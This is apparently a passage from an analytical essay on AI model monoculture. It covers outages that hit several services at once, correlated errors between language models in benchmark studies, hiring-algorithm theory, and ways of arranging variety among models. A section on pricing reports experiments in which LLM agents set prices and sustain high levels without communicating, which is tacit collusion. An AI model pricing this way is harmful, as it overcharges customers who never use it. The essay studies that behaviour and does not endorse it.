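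Makers of specialised models often replace restrictive licences with more permissive ones. This makes the models easier to share, but Laufer and colleagues note that it may breach the original terms. A firm that depends on such a model could therefore have to stop using it after a legal dispute.

Open weights protect users better against a model's withdrawal. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5, its customers had no copy to run. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it even if the developer withdraws it. A stored copy can also preserve the model for years at almost no cost, much as dormant seeds preserve a plant species through a drought.

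A model doesn't improve in storage, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3 did not regain their users on OpenRouter even though their weights are open. Bringing back an old model also takes hardware, compatible software and people who know how to run it. Laufer and colleagues studied a single snapshot of Hugging Face, so their data can't show how often people bring old models back.

A reserve of old models is therefore more useful as insurance than as a way for models to alternate in the market. It would be most valuable if several current models had learned the same fault from a common teacher, because a model that predates the teacher could not have learned the fault from it. Keeping two models with separate origins would give more protection than keeping 50 descendants of one model.

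### Separate models that go down together

Otherwise unrelated models can depend on the same cloud provider, network or power supply. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages at the same time. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) described this as unusual. 财联社, a Chinese financial news service, reported in *美国AI服务发生大规模“宕机”事件 ChatGPT、Claude、Grok均受影响* (2026) that complaints about Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot also rose. Although the coding tool Cursor had three suppliers, it said that the failures of all three had disrupted some of its functions.

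The providers identified no common cause for the outages, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. An Anthropic employee mentioned an infrastructure problem, and some commentators suspected Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors. But the two faults Cloudflare listed that day affected narrower services.

Coincidence seems unlikely. If each service were down 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three would be down together for only about half a minute a year. But that doesn't prove they shared a faulty component. The trouble began at about 9:30, as American office workers were starting their day, and heavy demand can strain separate systems at the same time. Users who leave one failed service may also overload the next, so the ability to switch models could help spread the failure.

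Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, reports that a network upgrade and a hidden software bug disrupted Microsoft's services for more than 24 hours in November, including Copilot, its assistant for office software. Haranas names OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations affected, but the outage may have disrupted only their email and office software, not their AI models.

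During the September outage, Zhipu announced that its service was still running. If Anthropic is right that Zhipu trained its GLM models partly on Claude's reasoning, GLM would have been a good substitute for Claude that morning but perhaps poor at catching Claude's mistakes.

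## Do different models make the same mistakes?

A second model that keeps running when the first is down can catch the first model's mistakes only if the two are wrong about different cases. *Error correlation* measures how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same cases.

### The arithmetic of a second opinion

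Two models that are each wrong on 10 per cent of cases are both wrong on only 1 per cent if their mistakes are independent. For an error rate p and an error correlation r, the general rule is:

share of cases that both get wrong = p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two models are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong 1 per cent of the time. A correlation of 0.5 between their mistakes raises this to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 per cent. When the first model is wrong, the second is then right only 45 per cent of the time, instead of 90 per cent.

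For larger groups, statisticians calculate how many independent models would carry as much information as n correlated ones:

equivalent number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Averaging ten models whose errors correlate at 0.5 reduces variance only as much as averaging about 1.8 models with independent errors. Averaging n models with independent errors divides the variance by n, and a correlation of r between each pair multiplies the result by 1 + (n − 1)r. Here that factor is 5.5, and 10 ÷ 5.5 is about 1.8.

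| Error correlation | Both of two models wrong | Ten models count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 1 |

The equivalent number can't rise above 1/r, however many models join. When r is 0.5, that limit is 2. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a limit of this kind for language models trading in simulated markets. For the part of their trading that the gap between price and underlying value did not explain, averaging over an unlimited number of models would still leave about half of a single model's variance.

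This equivalent number is different from the effective number of models that Raman and colleagues calculated from OpenRouter's traffic. Ten models that each get a tenth of the traffic have an effective number of 10, even if their errors give them an equivalent number of 1.8.

### Pairs and whole groups

The correlation between pairs doesn't settle how often every model fails. Suppose three models answer 100 questions, each is wrong on ten, and every pair is wrong together on five. The error correlation of each pair is then 0.44, but the mistakes can overlap in two very different ways:

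| | Questions all three get wrong | Questions a majority gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same five questions defeat every model | 5 | 5 |
| Each pair shares a different five | 0 | 15 |

A job applicant who needs only one of three employers to read a CV correctly is safe in the second case. A hospital that follows the majority of three models is better off in the first case, because in the second the majority would be wrong more often than any single model.

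Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all models fail on the same problem, then measured that rate for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. Statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1 to 2.3 per cent. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be from about 3 to 8 per cent, and a mistake in the answer key would also count as a failure by every model.

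In other tests too, it was uncommon for every model to fail. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) gave 50 language models six prediction tasks, with four variations of the prompt. They found real similarity between models, but few cases in which a person would have had no model to turn to. Changing the prompt produced some variety even in a single model's predictions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered 305 closed questions. All of them were right on 95, and all were wrong on only five.

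Counts of unanimous failures can make a group of models look safer than it is. One weak model that guesses correctly is enough to prevent a unanimous failure, but its guess helps little if users can't tell which model to believe.

### The leaderboard study

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looks for shared mistakes among more than 350 language models, mainly using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's Helm. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

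| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Actual agreement when both were wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

The last row adds up three coefficients from the study's regression. On Helm, agreement rose far more with high accuracy than with a shared developer. A customer who buys leading models from two rival companies may therefore get less variety than the company names suggest. In the most extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

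These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which is different from error correlation. Two models could each make 1,000 mistakes, share only ten of those questions, and still give the same wrong answer on all ten. Agreement matters when people combine models' answers by voting, because different wrong answers at least show that something is amiss. But if both models wrongly reject an applicant, the harm to the applicant doesn't depend on whether they made the same error.

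Chen's data include error correlations for a smaller group of 15 models. Errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family. On a mixture of benchmarks, the correlation was 0.46 for different families and 0.53 for the same family. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.38 and 0.40.

### The newest models

Most of the models on those leaderboards are now out of date. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July 2026, along with Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model had to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs with a known preference. All three were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. Five small open-weight models were right 66 per cent of the time on average, and their errors correlated at 0.20.

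The correlation between the errors of a frontier model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Errors in such a pair are nearly independent, though one model is wrong far more often than the other.

A test of two even newer models produced a higher figure. Mehra, Routledge and colleagues (2026), in *FinGREAT*, asked 44 models to match 483 passages from American companies' annual reports to 11 accounting relationships. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, with 35 errors each. If their errors had been independent, both models would have been wrong on the same passage two or three times. They were both wrong on 27 passages, an error correlation of about 0.75. Someone who used one of these models to check the other would have had a chance to catch only eight of the other's 35 errors.

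The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the result may not hold for normal use. The three accounting experts who prepared the answer key also disagreed about some passages, so a model's answer could be marked wrong there and still be defensible.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine slightly older models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

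| Models | Error correlation | Count as | Limit for any number of such models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.8 of 5 | 5.0 |
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 | 2.6 |
| Chen's 15 models, mixed benchmarks | 0.46 | 2.0 of 15 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 | 1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 0.75 | 1.1 of 2 | 1.3 |

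The tasks and scoring differ between rows, so the table is not evidence that correlation is rising over time. It does rule out assuming that models' errors are independent in any of these groups.

### Similar models or hard questions?

Models can fail on the same cases simply because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 20 of every 100 cases are hard, and each of two models gets every easy case right but has an independent 50% chance of getting each hard case wrong. On average, each model is wrong on ten cases, and both are wrong on five. The error correlation is 0.44, although the models have nothing in common except which cases are hard for them.

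In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue on these grounds that measured excess agreement depends on how much agreement the analyst expects from unrelated models. The leaderboard study, which Garg also worked on, did not allow for difficulty. The new paper applies a method from educational testing to the same two leaderboards, estimating each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Allowing for difficulty greatly reduced the apparent correlations, and some on Helm changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

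But the estimates of question difficulty come from the same models being compared. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations among them were indistinguishable from noise, because any question that all of them missed looked like a hard question. The correlations appeared once the analysis included other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions. A low correlation can therefore mean either that the models make mistakes independently or that every model in the sample has the same blind spot.

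Jo and colleagues could not decide between these explanations for Helm. On Hugging Face, some of the correlation remained. The models there formed two clusters that corresponded more closely to who had made them than to which subjects they were good at, and Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists. They also prove that a baseline with enough hidden features can explain away any pattern of agreement. They recommend choosing baselines on theoretical grounds, including varied models and questions, and checking whether the conclusion changes between reasonable baselines.

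This objection weakens explanations of shared mistakes more than predictions of them. In the example with 20 hard cases, both models fail on 5 per cent of cases whatever the reason, so a user who expected 1 per cent has underestimated the risk. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra likewise still had 27 mistakes in common. The reason matters for reducing joint failures. If two models learned the same error from the same data, a third model with a different origin could help. If the cases are simply hard, the user needs a better model, because one that is only different may fail on them too.

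Kohli had a measure of difficulty that didn't depend on the models. A hundred people had labelled each item, so their disagreement showed how hard people found it. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation between models was 0.06, compared with 0.39 in the real data. Difficulty for people therefore explains little of the overlap. The items that are hard for models may not be the ones that are hard for people, but the models also shared a bias. When all nine were wrong, about half of their wrong answers reported a contradiction that wasn't there.

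Hossain and colleagues used the small open-weight models to estimate how difficult each question was. After they adjusted for difficulty, the average correlation among frontier models was almost unchanged, at 0.47. This is a weaker test than Kohli's, because the questions that weak models get wrong are a poor predictor of the ones strong models get wrong.

Faulty answer keys could account for more of the correlation among accurate models than among less accurate ones. Suppose two models each make mistakes on 5 per cent of two-option questions, independently, and the key is wrong for 3 per cent of the questions. If their answers were marked against that key, their apparent errors would correlate at about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues changed some labels at random and found little effect on the correlation, but they used open-weight models that were wrong on more than a third of the pairs. A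 few bad labels make up a much larger share of the apparent errors of a model that is right 92 per cent of the time.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 small models that estimated unknown quantities. Their average errors on each question correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods that limit the influence of extreme values. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5 per cent of the reference answers, but removing those questions changed the average error by only about 5 per cent. Errors were not noticeably more similar among models from the same family.

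### Do better models fail more alike?

If accuracy itself makes errors more similar, using several models will protect less against mistakes as the models improve. The leaderboard study suggests that it does, but multiple-choice questions could produce the same pattern even if the models share no flaw. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong option and two implausible ones. If two weak models choose among all three at random, they will agree a third of the time when both are wrong. Strong models rule out the implausible options, so whenever two of them are wrong, they give the same answer.

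Kim, Garg and colleagues acknowledge that better models may tend to choose wrong answers that are closer to the right one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this with a baseline, estimated from all the other models, for how often two wrong answers to the same question match. This correction has the weakness that Jo and colleagues describe. If the same training data leads every model to choose the same wrong option, the baseline counts that shared error as expected agreement.

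The pattern was reversed for computer code, where models have no list of options to choose from. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and compared which tests the programs failed. About two thirds of the pairs of models shared significantly more failures than chance would produce, but the strongest models' failures were the most distinctive. The excess overlap between GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash was a third of that between the most similar pair of weak models.

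Stronger models may avoid the elementary slips that weak programs share, which would make their remaining faults less alike. However, the models tested were mostly small or older, and there appears to be no comparable test of code from the late-2026 frontier models. The figure of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found still suggests that accuracy and similarity can go together, but whether one generally leads to the other remains an open question.

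### New cases

A second opinion is most valuable when a case is unlike anything a model has seen before. Forecasting can provide such cases, because nobody can look up the outcome in advance. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and at 0.78 after excluding questions whose outcomes were probably in their training data. With errors this correlated, three forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

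Part of that 0.77 comes from how Spiro measures error, which is the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would be identical on every question. The figure therefore reflects shared ignorance as well as shared mistakes. The comparison with humans is also indirect, because the human range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same 568 questions.

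*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares the errors of four Claude models and two Qwen models on events from before and after their training ended. The correlation between the models' squared errors averaged 0.42 for the earlier events and 0.62 for the later ones. Among the Claude models alone, it rose from 0.53 to 0.75. The paper suggests that the models all treat unfamiliar questions cautiously, by staying close to how often such events usually happen. This is sensible for each model, but it means that a second model helps least when neither knows the answer.

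Some of the hardest questions on Colombian law depended on very recent rulings, such as a 2024 Constitutional Court decision that the models' training data did not cover. When a court changes the law, every model trained before the change can become wrong about it on the same day. A change in conditions can therefore lead models to make the same new mistakes, even if it also moves users from one model to another.

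### Different code, same fault

Similar output is easier to measure than shared errors, but it is an unreliable substitute. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Many of the programs include a seed, an arbitrary number that makes their random choices repeatable. By May 2026, 91.9 per cent of the programs with a seed used 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. The fitted trend put that share at about 42 per cent when ChatGPT appeared.

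Variable names and routine steps such as loading data also became more alike. Burtch found no convergence in the choice of machine-learning algorithm or the overall approach to a problem. Burtch suggests that people leave the dull details to the assistant and make the important decisions themselves. If so, coding assistants have standardised the style of programs more than their substance, at least in contests that reward a distinctive solution. Burtch did not measure whether the programs failed on the same inputs.

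Programs that look different can contain the same fault. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program. Those programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would. Ron and colleagues gave the specification to coding agents instead, then ran the 48 programs that passed an initial screening on a million random inputs. On 429 of those inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent.

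Much of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs by different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

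Groups of three programs that voted still failed less often than single programs, with an average of 131 failures instead of 387. But one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures. Voting easily corrects for one bad program, but it cannot correct a fault that two of the three share.

The human programmers had never communicated, yet they also made the same mistakes as one another, probably because some parts of the task make those mistakes likely. Shared mistakes therefore can't all be blamed on AI. AI models are unusual in how many users can depend on a few of them at once.

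### Error correlation and response correlation

Response correlation, or how similarly two models respond to changing conditions, affects whether fluctuation can keep both in use. If both stay, what users gain depends partly on error correlation, or how much the models tend to make the same mistakes.

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared most of their mistakes in the accounting test. A price cut by OpenAI or a government order against Anthropic could still move users from Fable to Astra, so their response correlation could be low or even negative. Conversely, a frontier model and a small open-weight one may make nearly independent errors, but if a hospital runs both through the same cloud service, an outage there stops both. A rule against using AI in diagnosis would also end the use of both.

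| | Low error correlation | High error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| **Low response correlation** | Fluctuation can help both survive, and each can catch the other's mistakes | Fluctuation can help both survive, but they fail on the same cases |
| **High response correlation** | Each could catch the other's mistakes, but fluctuation does little to keep both in use | Fluctuation does little to keep both in use, and users would gain little if it did |

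The two correlations are connected when the changing condition is the kind of work users need. If model A gains users in months with more coding and model B gains them in months with more legal work, each is probably better at something. Their errors must then differ somewhat, but perhaps not enough to help. Suppose A is wrong on 5 per cent of coding tasks and 15 per cent of legal ones, and B is the reverse. If the weaker model in each field makes every mistake the better one makes, both still fail on 5 per cent of all tasks. That is five times the 1 per cent expected from two models that each fail independently on 10 per cent of tasks.

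Prices, outages and most rules have no such connection with errors. OpenRouter's customers moved to Luna and Terra during the discount because of the price, so their move doesn't show whether those models would have caught the mistakes of the models they replaced.

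## What a mixture of models gains and costs

Buyers and regulators could deliberately keep several models in use rather than rely on changing conditions to do so. But a mixture means some people use a model that isn't the most accurate or the cheapest, so it is worth having only where the benefit of variety outweighs that loss.

### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

The best-known argument for variety comes from hiring. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) cites a report that over 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring-tool vendor, HireVue. Each company may have chosen sensibly, but *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that such choices can lower the average quality of everyone's hires, even if the shared algorithm never breaks down and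 is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces.

In their main model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own recruiter or the shared algorithm, then hires the highest-ranked person still available. The two recruiters make independent mistakes, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

A small case with invented numbers shows what can happen. Three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to a firm. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's formulas, each extra pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely, here by a factor of 2 for a recruiter and 2.2 for the algorithm. A recruiter then puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. The average values of the hires are:

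| | Firm that hires first | Firm that hires second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 71.4 | 52.7 | 62.1 |
| Both use the algorithm | 73.9 | 50.0 | 61.9 |

If only one firm adopts the algorithm, its average rises from 62.1 to 64.1 and its rival's falls to 61.4. The rival then gains by adopting it too, which raises its average to 61.9. Both firms end up slightly below where they started, and neither can improve by being the only one to go back to its recruiter.

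When firms share a ranking, the one that hires second bears the loss, because the top candidate is already taken and it always gets the runner-up. If it used its own ranking, it would often get its own first choice, who is better on average than a runner-up.

The loss in this example is only 0.2 per cent, and it occurs only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3 and 60.5 per cent of the time. Below that range, the firms wouldn't both adopt the algorithm, and above it, both would gain. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4 per cent under different assumptions. They also describe a standard ranking model in which sharing an algorithm does no harm.

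*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that if firms choose freely among any number of shared and private rankings, the total value of their hires is at least half of what the best possible set of choices would give.

The proof compares the people hired under the firms' actual choices with those hired under the best ones. Some of the people a firm would hire under the best choices have already gone to an earlier firm, so their value isn't lost. If these people account for at least half of the best total, the result follows. Otherwise, more than half of that total comes from people still available, and firms could get at least that much by switching to the rankings they would use under the best choices. Since no firm gains by switching, they must already be getting at least that much.

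The guarantee requires that no candidate has a negative value and that each ranking is more likely to order any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. A possible loss of half is still large, so the result rules out a collapse in quality but doesn't show that the harm is small.

### The same number of jobs

The worry that every employer in a city will reject the same applicant is more familiar than the worry that the average quality of hires will fall slightly. Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan (who also co-wrote the 2021 paper) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the firms use one algorithm or 90.

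A shared algorithm leaves out the ten people it ranks lowest. With 90 different algorithms, someone can be left out even if every firm ranks them second. More people would get jobs under a mixture if every firm hired everyone above a fixed score, but only because that rule creates more jobs.

A mixture doesn't necessarily spread bad luck more evenly over time either. Suppose firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C and firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its first choice, so A and C get jobs and B doesn't. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire C and A, and B is left out again.

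This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture excludes more people, provided the number of jobs is fixed. It doesn't settle whether people are owed a chance at a job. Jain, Creel and Wilson argue, following the philosopher John Broome, that an applicant with a slightly weaker claim to a job should have a slightly smaller chance of getting it, rather than no chance. Hedden and Raghavan reply that fairness may require giving jobs to the people with the strongest claims. They add that a mixture could give applicants chances that are further from the fair ones than a single ranking does.

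### Pooled information and exploration

Hedden and Raghavan find the case for variety stronger when it is based on information. They simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates, and the firms hired better people when each had its own independent estimate of every candidate than when all shared one equally accurate estimate.

But a single system that averaged all the firms' estimates did best. If each estimate has a typical error of 0.5, as in the simulations, averaging ten independent estimates reduces the error to about 0.16. If the errors correlate at 0.5, which is within the range measured for AI models, averaging reduces the typical error only to about 0.37. Correlated errors therefore weaken the case for a combined system as well as for a mixture.

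A mixture can also produce better evidence about which option is best. Suppose a shared system always recommends whichever of two products has the better record so far. If the better product gets a few bad early reviews, the system may stop recommending it and never collect the reviews that would correct its record. Several systems that don't share their records each have a separate chance to avoid this error. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate systems are more likely than a shared one to produce the evidence that identifies the better product.

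The theorem assumes that nobody experiments, but large platforms do, and even small differences in taste can keep some users trying a neglected product. Hiring also forces some exploration, because firms can't all hire the same person. In simulated hiring over 200 rounds, separate systems still did better than a single system, but a single system that started with all their information made better hires than they did and learned about as much.

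In principle, one combined system can match or beat a mixture of models, but building it may be impractical because someone would have to collect all the information the separate systems use. If one firm gives applicants a personality test and another reads their social media, the combined system needs both. To replace the judgement of hundreds of hiring managers, its builders might have to keep asking the managers for their opinions.

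### Failures that the reply leaves out

Hedden and Raghavan consider exclusion, people's control over their own prospects, and information. A simultaneous breakdown is a different problem from all three. When a hiring system shared by every firm goes down, the number of jobs doesn't change, but no firm can fill them until the system recovers.

Combining models can raise or lower this risk. Suppose a system uses five models, each unavailable 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If it needs all five, it is down 4.9 per cent of the time. If it can run on any one of them, model outages almost never stop it. But a fault in the software that combines the models still cuts off every user at once, as does a successful attack on that software or a government order against it.

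The argument about a fixed number of places also fails where one person's loss doesn't benefit anyone else. If every hospital's model misses the same early tumour, no other patient gains. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to later work for this kind of reason. A combined system could still help in these fields if its models make different mistakes.

### Models that set prices

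A lack of variety among models can also hurt people who never use them, such as the customers of firms that let AI set prices. Sellers can keep prices high without an agreement if each learns that undercutting the others starts a price war. High prices are easier to sustain when competitors behave predictably, so a mixture of models might protect customers.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this in September with cheap models from four developers, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Four simulated firms sold similar products that cost 1.00 to make. Each firm's model set a price in each of 200 rounds, knowing the recent prices and its own sales and profits, and the models could not communicate. Full competition would produce a price of 1.33, and a cartel that maximised joint profit would charge 2.05. Lee's collusion index is 0 at the competitive profit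 and 1 at the cartel's. These are averages over 20 runs of each market:

| Models setting prices | Collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
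| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The market with a different model for every firm had the lowest average price and was the only one significantly less collusive than the average uniform market, which scored 0.40. The mixture of Gemini and Claude was the most collusive market. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and both had almost stopped changing their prices after about 30 rounds, so any high price they had reached by then tended to last.

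The index can be low even when prices are high. The four GPT firms earned little because their prices drifted above even the cartel's price and they lost customers.

The result for the fully mixed market is tentative. After a correction for testing seven mixtures, it remained significant on one statistical test but not on another. Every market that included GPT scored 0.35 or less, and Lee did not test a mixture of three different models without it. The fully mixed market's low score could therefore come from GPT's frequent price changes rather than from variety.

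An earlier experiment, reported in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that two pricing agents built on the same DeepSeek model kept prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The excess fell to 10 per cent when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one had less data on its competitor's past prices. It was still 21 per cent when a large model was paired with a smaller one, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Firms using the same model can therefore behave differently if their goals or information differ, and using different models does not ensure that they will.

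### Several models from one set of data

Developers or buyers who want models that make different mistakes might train several themselves. In *Monoculture Robust Learning* (November 2026), Lee Cohen, Jon Kleinberg and Omer Reingold work out when this can succeed. They consider models that answer yes or no and learn from the same set of data, and ask how often all of them get the same case wrong.

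Whether adding models helps depends on why they fail. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare form of a disease, and the training data cover 1,000 randomly chosen patients. There is a 37 per cent chance that the data include nobody with the rare form. All the models may then miss it, and training 50 models instead of two doesn't add the missing cases. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent takes about 4.6 times as much data, and reducing it to 0.1 per cent takes about 6.9 times as much. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this kind of increase.

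Training again can help if the failure comes from chance events inside the training process, such as the random numbers a model starts from. Let q be the chance that one trained model gets a particular case wrong, and let ρ limit how often its answer changes when the data are redrawn but the random numbers stay the same. For most sets of data, if q is below one half, the chance that k models all fail on that case is at most:

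(2q + √ρ)^k

If q is 0.1 and ρ is 0.01, the limit for five models is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. This limit holds for at least 90 per cent of the data sets the developer might have drawn. The formula is conservative, since it gives a limit of 30 per cent for a single model when the true failure rate is 10 per cent.

Developers can also split the data and train each model on a separate part. The models' errors on a given case are then independent, but each model has less data to learn from. In the simplest setting, where some rule the models could learn classifies every case correctly, two models trained on separate halves can have a lower guaranteed maximum rate of joint failure than two copies of one model trained on all the data.

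Most firms instead adapt a large model that someone else has trained, which brings shared errors back. Suppose a base model is equally likely to be good or bad for a certain kind of case, and that models adapted from a good base never fail on such cases, while those adapted from a bad base fail 20 per cent of the time. Each adapted model then fails 10 per cent of the time on average. Two models that share a base both fail 2 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for two with separate bases. Three models all fail together 0.4 per cent of the time if they share a base, and 0.1 per cent if their bases are separate.

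These theorems concern yes-or-no classification with a known right answer, so they don't give error rates for chatbots. The point about missing evidence applies more widely, though.

### Arranging variety on purpose

The main deliberate measures have different effects on how many models are in use and on how far their errors overlap:

| Measure | Models in use | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Assign different models to different users | More | Lower only if someone selects for it |
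| Choose at random among equally good models | More | Barely lower in a hospital simulation |
| Hold a lottery for borderline cases | No change | Lower for those cases |
| Buy from several suppliers | More | Depends on how separate the models' origins are |
| Rotate the tests that models must pass | Uncertain | Perhaps lower if buyers use different tests |

Suppose a health ministry uses model A in every hospital, and A misdiagnoses 100 of every 1,000 patients. Model B misdiagnoses 150, but only 20 of them are patients A also gets wrong. If half of the hospitals switch to B, the average error rate rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent. But the share of patients whom every hospital would misdiagnose falls from 10 to 2 per cent, so a second opinion from a hospital that uses the other model becomes far more useful.

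If every hospital used A with a backup, C would catch 80 of A's 100 errors, while B would catch only 40. Using C would take more work, because a doctor has to settle each disagreement, and A disagrees with C on 210 cases but with B on only 60. The ministry can make this choice only if it tests the models on the same cases. According to Hedden and Raghavan, some critics of monoculture have proposed making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate hiring or lending in a sector. Such a law would limit market shares but wouldn't stop firms from choosing A and B, which make many of the same errors.

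Choosing at random among good models may be an easier way to get variety, but it produced less variety than was possible in a test by Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), reported in *Allocation Multiplicity*. Using data based on a hospital programme for patients with chronic illnesses, they applied several methods, each of which produced hundreds of models with nearly equal accuracy. Each model selected the patients it rated most likely to qualify. Two randomly chosen models gave a patient the same outcome about 95 per cent of the time. The figure would have been about 75 per cent if the selections had been drawn from all possible selections with as many qualified patients. Depending on the method, between 10 and 30 per cent of qualified patients were never selected by any model, probably in part because their data led every model to rate them as poor candidates.

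A lottery can do more than a mixture of models while using only one model. In the version that Jain, Wang and colleagues tested, three quarters of the places go to the model's top candidates. A weighted lottery fills the rest from the next-ranked candidates, who number twice the remaining places. The share of selected patients who were qualified fell by about two percentage points at most. People in the lottery have a one-in-two chance on average, and someone with that chance in separate lotteries at three hospitals would miss out at all three one time in eight. Without lotteries, three hospitals sharing a model would all turn down anyone just below its cut-off. Lotteries suit places on a programme but not diagnosis, where a random answer adds error.

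Buying from several suppliers does the most to keep models in service. In the earlier example of a market with fixed costs, a developer needed a tenth of all users to break even. If large buyers promised that much business to a second supplier, its model could survive a long bad spell however conditions changed. The buyers would face higher prices or weaker performance whenever the second model was behind, but they would have a substitute during an outage, as long as the two suppliers didn't depend on the same cloud service. Protection against mistakes is less certain, since Kim, Garg and colleagues found enough overlap between companies' models to warn that using several "is not a panacea".

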